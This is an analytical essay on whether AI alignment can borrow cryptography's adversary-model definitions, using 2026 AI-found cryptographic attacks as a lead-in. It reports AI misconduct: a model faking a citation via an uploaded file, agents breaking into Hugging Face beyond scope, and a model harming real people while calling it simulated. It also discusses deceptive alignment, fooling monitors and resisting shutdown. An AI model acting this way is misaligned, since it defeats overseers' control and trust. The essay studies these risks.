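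HAWK's designers had a proof that forging signatures is at least as hard as solving their lattice problem. *Summary of the HAWK attack*, posted on the same blog, attributes the failure to the designers' estimate of how hard that problem was and finds nothing wrong with the proof. Claude wrote the summary, which warns that it may contain errors, but this explanation fits Anthropic's account. Such an estimate has to come from people trying to solve the problem, because a reduction can't supply it. HAWK had already been through two rounds of expert review over two years. The model found the attack with about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing, by combining tools that specialists already had, so the reviewers' failure to find one had been weaker evidence of the problem's hardness than it looked.

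Alongside the HAWK result, Anthropic announced an attack on a version of AES, the standard cipher for secret-key encryption, with 7 rounds of scrambling instead of the usual 10. The attack is 200 to 800 times faster than an earlier one. It is a chosen-plaintext attack, which the game allows, but the attacker must first obtain encryptions of 2^105 chosen messages under one key, which no one could do. The attack also doesn't work on the full cipher.

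### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted a much better-known conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. Trying every choice takes 2^n steps, and cleverer methods had only lowered the constant in the exponent. ETH held that this constant can't be made arbitrarily close to zero. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) states it precisely as the claim that there is some constant c > 0 such that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in about 2^(cn) steps.

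In *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz*, a page of blog posts, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly exp(n/√log n). Because √log n keeps growing, the exponent eventually drops below cn for every constant c > 0, which refutes the hypothesis. But √log n grows extremely slowly. According to *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026), algorithms of the type Anthropic found don't beat the best older method on general 3-SAT until the problem has around 2^6000 variables, far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe.

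This doesn't break encryption. RSA never depended on ETH. The best known factoring method already has an exponent that grows roughly as the cube root of the number's length, far more slowly than n/√log n, and RSA keys are already made long enough to allow for this. Symmetric ciphers such as AES do rely on no attack being much faster than trying every key. An attacker could write the search for an AES key as a 3-SAT problem, but for a 128-bit key that takes thousands of variables. With 10,000 variables, and ignoring constants, 2^(n/√log n) is about 2^2,700, while trying every key takes 2^128 steps. The definitions in the previous section are also unaffected, since they only require that no *polynomial-time* attack exists, and this running time is far above any polynomial.

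### November and December 2026

On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, again with results that unreleased Claude models had found. These matter more directly, because NIST's main new standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on lattice problems. Both are post-quantum, meaning they are designed to withstand quantum computers. In one of these problems, learning with errors, the attacker must recover secret numbers from equations that are each slightly wrong. Both standards use structured lattices, whose repeating patterns keep the keys short.

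The main paper gives a quantum algorithm for some of these structured problems. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, so it grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports that Anthropic also released a version of the main results in Lean, a proof-checking language. At the key sizes people use, the new algorithm is much slower than existing attacks. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, more than 20 cryptographers who met that weekend to assess the findings, says the algorithm couldn't break even the smallest versions of the two standards with 2^1000 quantum operations.

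NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) adds that the result doesn't affect RSA. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers on the mainstream lattice schemes, and no better quantum attack on those that use unstructured lattices. In its announcement, reprinted in the newsletter thezvi, Anthropic wrote that the main result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices and that the other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured ones.

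Neither this lattice algorithm nor the attack on HAWK runs in polynomial time, so neither counts as a break under the asymptotic definition. But the attack on HAWK removed half the security its designers claimed, while the lattice algorithm has no effect at any real key size.

Two days later, on 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* quotes the agency as calling new discoveries by AI companies, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat". In a separate statement that day, the NSA and two other US government offices wrote that recent AI advances posed no immediate and widespread threat to cryptography. The move is urgent partly because adversaries are already storing encrypted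 traffic to decrypt later.

The NSA still requires the lattice-based ML-KEM and ML-DSA, at their highest settings, according to iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*. Daniele Micciancio, a member of the review group, points out in The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* that delaying the migration would be worse, because breaking the older systems would take a far smaller quantum computer than the new lattice attack needs.

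Different weaknesses prompted the NSA's warning. In their joint statement of 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said that the flaws they had found separately are unrelated to the lattice papers and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They named no algorithm and are withholding their methods. Both companies now plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended, starting with critical systems.

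### Can anyone list what has lost its support?

A reduction ties each guarantee to a named assumption, so if that assumption weakens, it should be possible to tell from the theorems which guarantees no longer hold. This is an advantage over the old ciphers, for which nobody could say in advance which discoveries would undermine their security.

The refutation of ETH tested the idea on an unusually large scale, though mostly outside cryptography. Hundreds of papers, perhaps thousands, had used ETH to show that particular problems have no fast algorithm. Their proofs work like a security reduction, turning a fast algorithm for the problem into one for 3-SAT. Within weeks, researchers were sorting the results. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) rebuilt many of the lower bounds on an older and weaker hypothesis. It rules out a 3-SAT algorithm whose running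 time has an exponent of n to any fixed power below 1, such as n^0.99, but allows an exponent of n/√log n. Suppose a reduction turns 3-SAT with s variables and conditions into another problem of size s². Under ETH, the exponent for that problem had to grow at least as fast as the square root of its size. Under the weaker hypothesis, researchers can still rule out an exponent equal to the size raised to the power 0.49.

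Some problems that lost their lower bound also gained a faster algorithm. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists Vertex Cover, which asks for a small set of points touching every link in a network, among the problems that inherit the speed-up. The paper finds no such speed-up for several problems whose solution must be connected. The natural way to encode connectedness for a 3-SAT algorithm takes about n log n variables. With that many variables, the new running time has an exponent of about n√log n, which is worse than trying every set of points.

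The sorting isn't automatic, however. The refutation also disproved a separate conjecture about how many conditions of a 3-SAT problem can hold at once, and neither company's paper mentioned it. NDTV, citing WIRED, reports that Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, expected around 50 of his own papers to become irrelevant or need another look. A theorem that depended on a refuted assumption may still be true or may turn out to be false. Researchers had used ETH to refute a conjecture that a certain network-editing problem has a fast algorithm. The refutation of ETH reopened the question, and *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) used a new argument to show that the conjecture was right.

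After SIDH was broken, cryptographers could similarly tell which schemes the attack affected. SQIsign, a signature scheme that also uses routes between elliptic curves, doesn't publish the extra points and survived. Trust in an assumption can also decline gradually, with no single date on which to act. A 2012 paper by Vadim Lyubashevsky, Chris Peikert and Oded Regev derives the hardness of a structured version of learning with errors from the hardness of problems on ideal lattices, a highly patterned kind of lattice. In June 2026 Daniel J. Bernstein wrote on the cr.yp.to blog that no expert would now advocate relying on ideal lattices as a foundation. If Bernstein is right, the theorem is still true but gives almost no reassurance, and an engineer who knows only that the scheme has a proof would be unable to tell.

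The public can't list the theorems broken by the weaknesses announced on 5 December, because nobody has said which assumption failed. It has only the companies' assurance that the post-quantum standards are not affected. Even with a complete list, an agency wouldn't know which of its machines depend on the broken theorems. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that the actions in the advisory include an inventory of everywhere an organisation uses cryptography, down to the checks that devices run on their own built-in software. Some of those devices may be impossible to update, and their owners will have to buy new ones.

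## Which parts of a security definition does alignment lack?

When someone breaks a hardness assumption, the definition of a secure scheme survives, and the engineers who replace the scheme still know what the new one has to resist. Alignment researchers have no such definition to fall back on. They do have partial answers for each of the four parts of an adversary model, if the AI model takes the attacker's place in the comparison. (Researchers dispute whether it belongs there.)

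### Goal

In the chosen-plaintext game, the referee compares the attacker's guess with the coin flip, so any two referees would agree on who won. Alignment has no rule like this for deciding whether a model has failed.

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, came with reports on six incidents. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, the company counts behaviour as misaligned if it is inconsistent with the model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes a case in which a model was being tested on how well it could cite public data. The model couldn't find what it needed, so it uploaded a file to a temporary hosting service and tried to cite the file.

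That looks like plain cheating, but someone still has to decide what the developers intended, and other cases will be harder. OpenAI's researchers report incidents to senior safety and alignment staff, who decide whether to investigate further. The company wrote that the industry has no explicit standards for disclosing misalignment. It plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* objects that OpenAI had already signed one relevant standard, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

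The word "intended" causes trouble in definitions of alignment generally, not only in one company's procedures. As Großmann argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), an intention can be an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence, or an outcome the user would have endorsed. If nobody settles beforehand which of these applies, people can call almost any bad outcome unintended afterwards. Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. The system did what its users wanted by the standards of that year. If Transformers later caused severe harm, someone judging by results could say the system had been misaligned all along.

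Großmann would judge a system as courts judge negligence, by what people could have known at the time. A security game is similar because its designer fixes the winning condition before anyone plays. A developer can write down this condition for a narrow task, such as keeping an agent to a list of approved actions. Großmann doubts that anyone can do so for open-ended use, because people's values conflict and change, and using AI may change them.

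The Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) calls a model misaligned when it "knowingly causes harm against the intent of the developer". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches skilled people across a wide range of tasks.) Some cases fit this definition easily. When OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, one of them wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope but that it should continue, because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. But the paper uses "knowingly" very broadly, to include cases where the model has learned a bias as a kind of instinct, and even cases where training has taught it to honestly believe that a harmful action is good. A referee would have to find out what training had taught the model, and its outputs might not reveal that.

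Even two referees who knew everything about a model might disagree about whether it is aligned, because researchers use the word "alignment" for different aims. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) distinguish three in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*. A system should reliably do the task its developers set, should not worsen undesirable trends in society, and should not pursue harmful ends of its own and perhaps take over. A recommender system that maximises clicks, as its designers wanted, meets the first aim but fails the second if its users become addicted.

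The aims can also conflict. Training a model to invent fewer facts reduces misinformation but also makes the model more competent, which someone worried about a takeover may not want without other safeguards. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, another 2026 paper, raises a related objection to how the word "safety" is used. It argues that AI developers treat a system as safe if it meets its intent, whereas safety engineers know that a system can meet a well-meant specification and still hurt people.

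### Access

The rules of a security game list everything the attacker can see. The equivalent list for an AI model would cover how much it knows about its training and its overseers, and whether it can tell a test from real work.

Published accounts of AI catastrophe differ on what the AI system knows. In 2022 DeepMind's AGI safety team summarised ten of these accounts in *Threat Model Literature Review*. Ajeya Cotra's account follows a hypothetical model called Alex, which learns that it is a machine-learning model, how its developers trained it and how its human evaluators think. Michael Cohen and colleagues start with a less informed system, which receives a reward for keeping a room at the right temperature. It runs experiments to learn whether the reward depends on the room's temperature or on the number the thermometer shows. If it finds that the reward depends on the number, it tampers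 with the thermometer. In Evan Hubinger's account the timing matters, because a model that understands its training before it has acquired the intended goal may behave well only to protect the goal it already has.

These differences affect which safeguards could work. A surprise test may catch a model that can't recognise tests, but developers learn little from using it on one that can. Großmann cites an experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues (2026), who trained models on texts describing how evaluators work. The models then refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks, which suggests that knowing about tests can make a model look safer than it is.

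Models can also be wrong about whether they are in a test. In July 2026, during cybersecurity evaluations at the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions against real people and stated that they were simulated parts of the evaluation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the situation for a range of models and built a new, fully simulated evaluation. They concluded that the evidence supports a hypothesis of "motivated reasoning". If they are right, a model's beliefs about its situation may depend partly on what it is trying to do, so a definition can't treat those beliefs as a fixed input. The definition would also have to specify whether a model fails when it does something harmful that it believes is pretend.

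Kerckhoffs's principle suggests the simpler approach of assuming that the model knows everything about its training and oversight except its overseers' random choices, such as which of its actions they will check today. Shah and colleagues propose something similar for human attackers, where the red team may get full knowledge of the safeguards to make up for the greater effort a real attacker might put in. But hiding from a model that it is being tested is harder than hiding a key. An attacker has no clues for guessing a random 128-bit key, whereas a test environment may differ from a real office in many small ways, and the designers may not know which of them the model will notice.

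### Resources

Cryptography gives the defender a large computational advantage. Alice can encrypt a message in a fraction of a second, and a security proof can allow the attacker far more computation than any real attacker could perform.

A model's overseers may have no advantage over it. Shah and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle to AI exceeding human ability, and they expect supervision to get harder as the gap widens. Their plan therefore uses AI systems to help supervise. The attack on HAWK, which a model found after expert reviewers had missed it, is a small example of such a gap.

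Shah and colleagues plan for AI that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, but they don't require their approach to withstand arbitrarily capable systems. They leave the new risks of superintelligence for later work. They justify this limit by assuming that ability grows fairly smoothly with inputs such as computing power and research effort, so developers can test their safeguards as models improve and catch a mistaken assumption in time.

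That is a reasonable way to plan research, but it is much less useful than a limit of 2^60 operations. A cryptographer can put the number of operations into a bound and calculate the attacker's chance of success, but nobody can calculate how likely a system at the 99th percentile is to find a hole in its own monitoring, or how much that chance would rise at the next scale. Cryptographers also have to revise their limits as computers get faster, but they can work out how much longer the keys need to be.

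Limiting an attacker's computation helps only if the attack requires more computation than the limit allows. In the worked reduction, winning the game meant distinguishing F from a random function. Alignment researchers have no accepted hard problem that a model would have to solve to misbehave unnoticed.

Some of the hardness also works against the overseers. Großmann collects such results, including a proof by Guy Katz and colleagues (2017) that checking even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Ball and colleagues (2026) constructed language models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. These worst-case results rule out a general guarantee from efficient prompt filtering, but they don't prove that any particular model is hard to check.

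### Success rate

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), an Oxford-led report, contrasts frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, with aviation and nuclear power, using numerical risk limits from both industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British regulators consider a risk of death from a nuclear plant unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per year of operation and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

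AI developers mostly rely on capability thresholds instead. A threshold might be the point at which a model could help someone build a biological weapon, and reaching it triggers extra safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues object that these thresholds establish whether a model could contribute to harm, but not how likely the harm is. Companies also use thresholds differently. Meta uses them to decide when to halt a release or stop development, while Anthropic and OpenAI use them to decide which safety and security standards apply.

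Another common measure is marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline. This resembles an attacker's advantage in a security game, but there the baseline is fixed at one half, whereas AI developers may compare a new model with people, with their own previous model, or with a competitor's. If every company shows only that its model is slightly riskier than the last one on the market, the total risk can keep rising without anyone exceeding a limit.

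An acceptable rate also needs a unit, such as per reply or per year. Suppose a model sends a billion replies a day and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe each day is about 63%. To guarantee a yearly risk of at most 1 in 10,000, the developer would have to limit the risk per reply to about 1 in 3.7 × 10^15. NIST's old password rule avoided this confusion by setting its limit for the whole life of the password.

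Testing can't confirm rates like these directly. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a billion, testers would need about three billion independent trials, representative of real use, without a failure. A deceptively aligned model could pass every trial and deliberately fail later, so its average over past trials is weak evidence about its worst case.

Researchers have begun to measure the risk in other ways. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) combines several easy-to-run tests into one score. Across 13 frontier models, the score correlated at 0.84 with failure rates in long simulations where models pursued harmful objectives while evading monitoring. The score is useful for ranking models, but someone still has to decide what failure rate is low enough and find out how well the simulations predict real failures.

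*Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) argues that the risk left after all safety measures is acceptable only if it is limited and justified, and if people can revise their assessment of it. Having used every available method isn't enough. These conditions are sensible, but two companies could apply them and set risk limits that differ by a factor of a thousand.

### Threat models as stories

Alignment researchers have written many threat models, but these may not serve as security definitions. According to Shah's slides, *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, a threat model usually contains a development model, which describes how people come to build powerful AI, and a risk model, which describes how that AI leads to catastrophe. Shah complained that the examples available then tended to have only one of the two. The familiar story of an AI that maximises some quantity at humanity's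 expense had no account of how anyone would build it. Stories based on language models had a plausible route to powerful AI but no account of what would go wrong.

The DeepMind team's 2022 review sorted its ten threat models by technical cause and by the path to disaster. The two causes are specification gaming, where the training feedback rewards the wrong behaviour, and goal misgeneralisation, where the system competently pursues an unintended goal in situations unlike its training. Eight of the ten models ended with an AI system seeking power. Five of those combined both causes, and three relied mainly on one.

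In the remaining two, the disaster doesn't depend on one power-seeking system. Andrew Critch, for example, described automated companies competing to increase production until they use up the farmland and drinking water people need. Replacing any one company would not change the outcome.

In the companion post, *Clarifying AI X-risk*, the DeepMind team also looked for a threat model its own members could accept. They asked how misaligned AI would most likely cause an existential catastrophe, setting aside how probable such a catastrophe was. In their answer, developers scale up existing methods and train the system on human feedback. The system acquires an unintended goal, plans how to achieve it and seeks power along the way. It hides this during training, its inner workings are too hard to interpret, and important people fail to understand the warning signs.

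The team concluded that alignment researchers might agree more than their disputes suggest, since many of the threat models gave similar reasons for the risk. Researchers still disagreed about how hard alignment is and what counts as a solution. A security definition is meant to settle the second question. In a later comment, a member of the team still endorsed the consensus model but was unsure how likely the part about deception was with large language models.

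So the 2022 review is evidence of considerable agreement about how harm might come about, but it doesn't contain an adversary model. The difference is clearest in the assumptions about what the AI can do. Joseph Carlsmith's account requires a system that outperforms the best humans at some important tasks, such as military strategy or persuasion. Cohen and colleagues assume that a sufficiently advanced system can probably beat a weaker opponent at any game it is possible to win. These assumptions set a minimum ability because they are meant to show that disaster could happen, whereas a security proof needs a maximum because it has to show that no attacker within that limit will succeed.

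Three years later, Shah and colleagues at DeepMind instead grouped risks by who, if anyone, intends harm. In misuse, a person tells the AI to do something harmful, such as attacking a power grid. In misalignment, the AI does harm that it knows its developers didn't want. In a mistake, the AI causes harm it didn't foresee, for example by overloading a power line that it doesn't know needs repair. Structural risks come from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, where changing any one of them alone would not have prevented the harm.

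Shah and colleagues group problems that need similar safeguards into four areas, but warn that the areas overlap and don't cover everything. For example, a misaligned AI might recruit a criminal to help it copy itself out of the company. Within misuse, "threat modelling" here too refers to stories, in this case realistic descriptions of the most plausible ways someone could do severe harm.

Richard Ngo would abandon the distinction between misuse and misalignment. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on research at OpenAI, Ngo argued that once AI systems act on their own, people will misuse them by telling them to go and do something. A misused system and a misaligned one may then behave almost identically.

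Much of the defensive work also overlaps. Detecting that a deceptively aligned model is about to change its behaviour is similar to detecting a backdoor trigger, an input that makes a secretly modified model misbehave. Ngo thinks policy depends more on who is involved. Releasing models openly might help terrorists make biological weapons, but if the main danger is a government that has the AI anyway, open models might help everyone else defend themselves. Ngo's alternative is the "misaligned coalition", a group of people and AI systems trying to seize power illegitimately, whoever leads it.

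Ngo's approach should suit cryptographers, whose definitions depend on what attackers can do, not on who they are. But Ngo sets no limits on what a coalition can do, and "illegitimate" still needs a definition. The old distinction also helps a defender judge an attacker's access, since a stranger with a chat window starts with far less than a model that already works inside the company's systems.

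Ziosi and colleagues found in 2026 that frontier AI still had a "notable lack of stable scientific consensus", which they attributed to the speed of technical change. One open problem they attribute to a lack of consensus is how to make models of AI risk comprehensive with so little historical data. They also explain in a footnote that the shared vocabulary misleads because threat modelling in cybersecurity identifies threats *to* a system, while in frontier AI it sometimes means identifying threats that the system poses to society. Their example traces how criminals might use AI to collect email addresses, write malicious software and send convincing messages, until small businesses lose money to ransom demands. An analyst can use such a chain to see where to intervene, but it covers only one strategy.

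### Is it too early for a definition?

There are good reasons to keep definitions loose for now. DeepMind's team deliberately left detail out of its consensus model because a more specific story was more likely to be wrong and to distract from the main points. Ziosi and colleagues worry about "premature closure around simplified risk scores" when a risk could unfold in many interacting ways. Jha and colleagues think it is too early to unify the AI ethics and AI safety literatures, because nobody has yet worked out where the two fields' aims conflict. They also warn against treating their own three categories as the only ones. Shah and colleagues think it plausible that powerful AI will exist by 2030, and they doubt that methods with strong theoretical guarantees will be ready in time.

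The history of cryptography gives us reason to worry less about getting a definition wrong. Goldwasser and Micali's definition left out attackers who can get ciphertexts decrypted, but it was still useful. Because its rules were written down, other cryptographers could see which attackers were missing and add them later, which would have been harder with a vague definition.

But Goldwasser and Micali had advantages that alignment researchers lack. They could draw on centuries of broken ciphers, while Ziosi and colleagues find no relevant historical data on loss of control. People who used ciphers also broadly agreed that outsiders shouldn't be able to read their messages. Alignment has competing aims, so a single definition adopted now would have to favour some over others, and a law or industry standard based on it could be slow to change.

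Researchers can be precise without agreeing on one definition. Jha and colleagues ask everyone who writes about alignment to state what they are trying to align, and with what. That would at least let readers tell when two papers are about different problems, but it would clarify only the goal. Authors would still have to specify what the model knows, how capable it may be and how often it may fail.

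## Does alignment have an attacker at all?

A description of an AI model's knowledge and capabilities is an adversary model only if something is working against the safeguards. Some alignment researchers would plan as if something always is. Others think this approach comes from computer security and doesn't fit how developers train AI.

### Optimisation without an enemy

The best-known case for planning this way comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). His *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) is a dialogue in which a security professional explains the job to a philanthropist. A program that takes one kilobyte of input has about 10^2400 possible inputs. If 10^100 of them make it misbehave, only about 1 in 10^2300 is bad, and a billion random inputs per second will almost certainly not include a bad one before the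 end of the universe. An attacker who understands the program may still find one.

The philanthropist concludes that the difficulty comes from facing a clever opponent. The professional replies that this is almost right, but "what matters isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part". Any process that selects strongly for some outcome can reach states that random testing would never reach, even if no one means harm.

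Yudkowsky gives an example in MIRI's *AI Alignment*, the text of a 2016 talk. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed giving an AI system the goal of compressing data about its environment, because science and art both do this. Yudkowsky pointed out that the system could score far higher by building a device that encrypts long strings of 1s and 0s and then reveals the key. Once the key was revealed, data that had looked random would compress to almost nothing. The system would do this to score well on its goal, not to oppose Schmidhuber.

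The argument has four premises:

1. The safeguards on an advanced AI system have flaws that its developers haven't noticed.
2. These flaws show up too rarely for ordinary testing to find them.
3. A strong search for some outcome will find a flaw if exploiting it helps to reach that outcome.
4. Building or running advanced AI involves such a search.

If all four hold, developers need safeguards that would withstand an intelligent attacker, even when nobody is attacking.

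The third premise applies only if exploiting the flaw helps. MIRI's *The Problem*, a 2025 statement of the institute's views, explains why it often would. If a system's goal is to move a ball up a hill, a person in the way is an obstacle, just as a wall would be. So is anyone who tries to change the system's goal or switch it off, since the ball would then be less likely to reach the top. The system needs only a goal and enough skill at getting around obstacles, not malice or an instinct for self-preservation.

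Yudkowsky's remedy is to rely on fewer assumptions rather than imagine more attacks. A programmer who worries about intruders might encrypt the password file and hide the key somewhere else. The professional in the dialogue would store only hashes, so that protecting the passwords doesn't depend on keeping the file secret. Yudkowsky would apply the same approach to an AI system that might improve itself overnight. He would have its developers make it stop after a set amount of improvement and wait for a programmer to check it. If the stop works, they don't need to guess how fast the system could improve.

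### An attacker that developers would have to build

Cryptographers can't choose whether attackers exist, but AI developers may have some choice. Yudkowsky said in the same talk that an AI system's code is "not an intelligent adversary if everything goes right".

Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle*, an entry on a reference site that Yudkowsky helped create, turns this into the design rule that developers should never run a computation that searches for ways to hurt them, even if they expect it to find nothing. If a system has an off-switch, they should first ask how to build a system that wouldn't interfere with the switch, and only then how to guard it. Guards and network barriers are like the concrete shell around a nuclear reactor, which engineers build in case the core melts down, even though no sensible plan includes a meltdown.

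The rule is hard to follow because a thorough enough search for ways to do almost any task will include ways to avoid being switched off. Suppose the developers add a reward for having an off-switch. The system then has a reason to keep the switch but stop people from pressing it. If they also add a rule that the system should favour the switch being pressed whenever people want it pressed, the system has a reason to influence what people want. Arbital calls implementing the principle a major open problem.

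The principle also limits what a cryptographic proof could do for alignment. A proof that some barrier holds against a hostile AI would be valuable, but it would cover only the fallback, because by MIRI's standard the main design has already failed once the AI is looking for a way through.

### Pope's objection

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, replied to Yudkowsky in 2023 that the comparison with security fails for the step in which developers give a model its values. A security measure that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers study it and switch to the 1% that still work. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce its error, but it doesn't adapt to defeat a technique that worked last time. An alignment technique that produces good values 99% of the time should therefore go on doing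 so, and Pope regards that as very close to a full solution.

Pope accepts that some users attack AI systems, and that a misaligned AI would be an adversary if someone built one. But that possibility doesn't make today's research a contest with such an AI. Pope also doesn't think that good values require perfect resistance to attack. Torture or starvation could make almost anyone act badly, but we don't conclude that everyone has bad values. It matters more whether a person, or an AI, steers away from situations like that. Pope observed that ChatGPT did not steer ordinary conversations towards breaking its own rules.

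Pope also argued that machine learning is too strange for intuitions from security to be useful. Researchers can often double a language model's size without redesigning anything else, or swap two neighbouring layers with little harm to its performance, whereas swapping two steps of a cryptographic protocol usually ruins it.

That comparison is weaker than the argument about gradient descent. It shows that models tolerate many changes that nobody chose to cause trouble, but the program in Yudkowsky's dialogue also tolerates random inputs and could run on them until the end of the universe. The 99% figure also has to be read together with the number of attempts. If failures were independent, a company that trained 50 models with such a technique would have about a 40% chance of producing at least one bad one. Whether that is nearly a solution depends on how much damage one bad model can do.

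In a later exchange, Pope and a critic agreed that training isn't trying to trick anyone and that a misaligned AI would be an opponent. They disagreed about how many combinations of training data and objective produce a well-aligned model, and so about how likely developers are to create a misaligned one. The critic thought that few combinations work, and that developers therefore need a security professional's suspicion when they choose what to train for. Pope thought that large models already generalise sensibly from limited instructions, and that researchers had made enormous progress on this.

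### False assumptions and simple optimisers

*Where Does Adversarial Pressure Come From?*, a short forum post, tries to answer Pope's kind of objection without supposing that anyone is hostile. A security assumption is either true or false, and developers are safe if all their assumptions are true, including the assumption that they have thought of everything. But training is meant to make a system better at working out what is true. Suppose developers delete dangerous material from the training data and assume that the model can't learn it any other way. A capable enough model might infer the missing material from the gap it left. The developers would then wish they had built a weaker model, which the post treats as the sign of an adversarial situation.

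*Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* (2024), a longer version by the same author, adds a case from biology. Michael Wade repeatedly selected insect populations for low numbers of adults. In some populations the adults ate more of the eggs and larvae, rather than breeding less as one might have expected. Wade had no opponent. There were several ways to get a small population, and selection didn't favour the one a person would have had in mind.

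A commenter objected that false assumptions are also dangerous in reactors and aircraft, which don't learn anything. A system that notices a false assumption might also do nothing about it, or tell someone. This is a good objection to the example of the deleted data, since a model that has worked out some dangerous chemistry need not use it. It is weaker against another example in the longer post, where developers train a model to write programs and penalise any security holes they find. If the model writes a program with a hole they can't detect, they give it full marks, and training strengthens whatever produced the hole. The argument therefore holds only where training rewards the model for exploiting a false assumption.

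Researchers at FAR, an AI safety organisation, have described how common such rewards could be. Many alignment plans use a helper model to score or check the main one. Training the main model to get high scores from the helper also trains it to find the helper's mistakes, so the "adversary" can be as simple as gradient descent. The pressure varies with the method. A model trained to imitate examples gains little from fooling a helper. A helper that only inspects the model gives it no direct training signal, but some pressure returns if developers use the results to decide whether to stop or change a training run. A model with long-term goals that knew about the inspection might also try to fool the helper.

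This partly answers Pope. Gradient descent doesn't generate new strategies for defeating an alignment technique, but if the technique is a fallible judge inside the training process, gradient descent will tend to reinforce bad behavior that the judge misses. Pope's advice to avoid rewarding bad actions is sound, but Pope admits that following it isn't easy, because developers often use learned reward functions whose exact shape they don't know.

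### Different reasons to assume the worst

In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argues that people assume the worst for several unrelated reasons and often confuse them. Each reason needs different evidence to support it.

One reason to assume an attacker is that something is optimising against you. Ten clever people checking a misaligned AI's plans will probably miss something, because the AI chooses plans whose problems they won't notice. It doesn't help that only a tiny fraction of possible plans are disastrous. To justify assuming an attacker for this reason, someone has to show that a selection process favours harmful options and is strong enough to find them. If there is no such process, the rarity of disastrous plans is reassuring.

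Another is that most of the available options are bad. Evan Hubinger and colleagues argue that there are more ways for training to end in deceptive alignment than in robust alignment. Gradient descent could then produce a deceptive model without any bias toward deception, just as someone who draws from a bag of mostly black balls will probably get a black one. The evidence would be an estimate of what training usually produces. If half the models that training could produce were aligned, the chance of getting an aligned one would be about half, and assuming the worst would be a mistake.

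Cryptographers often have a third reason, generality. They assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, although usually nobody does, because a method that works under that assumption also works in easier conditions. Alignment researchers sometimes design a training method on the assumption that they can't inspect a model's internal workings, simply because they want an alternative to inspection. Neither assumption needs evidence about real eavesdroppers or real models, but the problem must still be solvable. If an assumption makes the problem impossible, researchers have to relax it and accept a narrower result.

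People also choose pessimistic scenarios because their work could make the most difference there. If the chance of a good outcome follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve as alignment research progresses, a small amount of progress adds about 25 times as much to that chance at 50%, where the curve is steepest, as it does at 1% or 99%. Someone who thinks disaster unlikely should therefore work on scenarios that are worse than they expect, while someone who thinks it very likely should work on more hopeful ones. Shlegeris finds this reasoning in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Yudkowsky's sequel to the 2017 dialogue. In the sequel, the security professional thinks a careless project is so unlikely to succeed that small improvements aren't worth the effort.

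Many small risks can also add up. Shlegeris doubts that a terrorist will join a data-labeling team to poison an AI system's training data, but can imagine perhaps a hundred stories that are about as plausible. If each independently had a 0.5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be about 39%. This justifies low-effort precautions against each. If the list is short, or one precaution covers most of it, there is much less to do. Shlegeris also mentions Ryan Greenblatt's more general point that people tend to be too optimistic about their plans, which could be checked against past forecasts.

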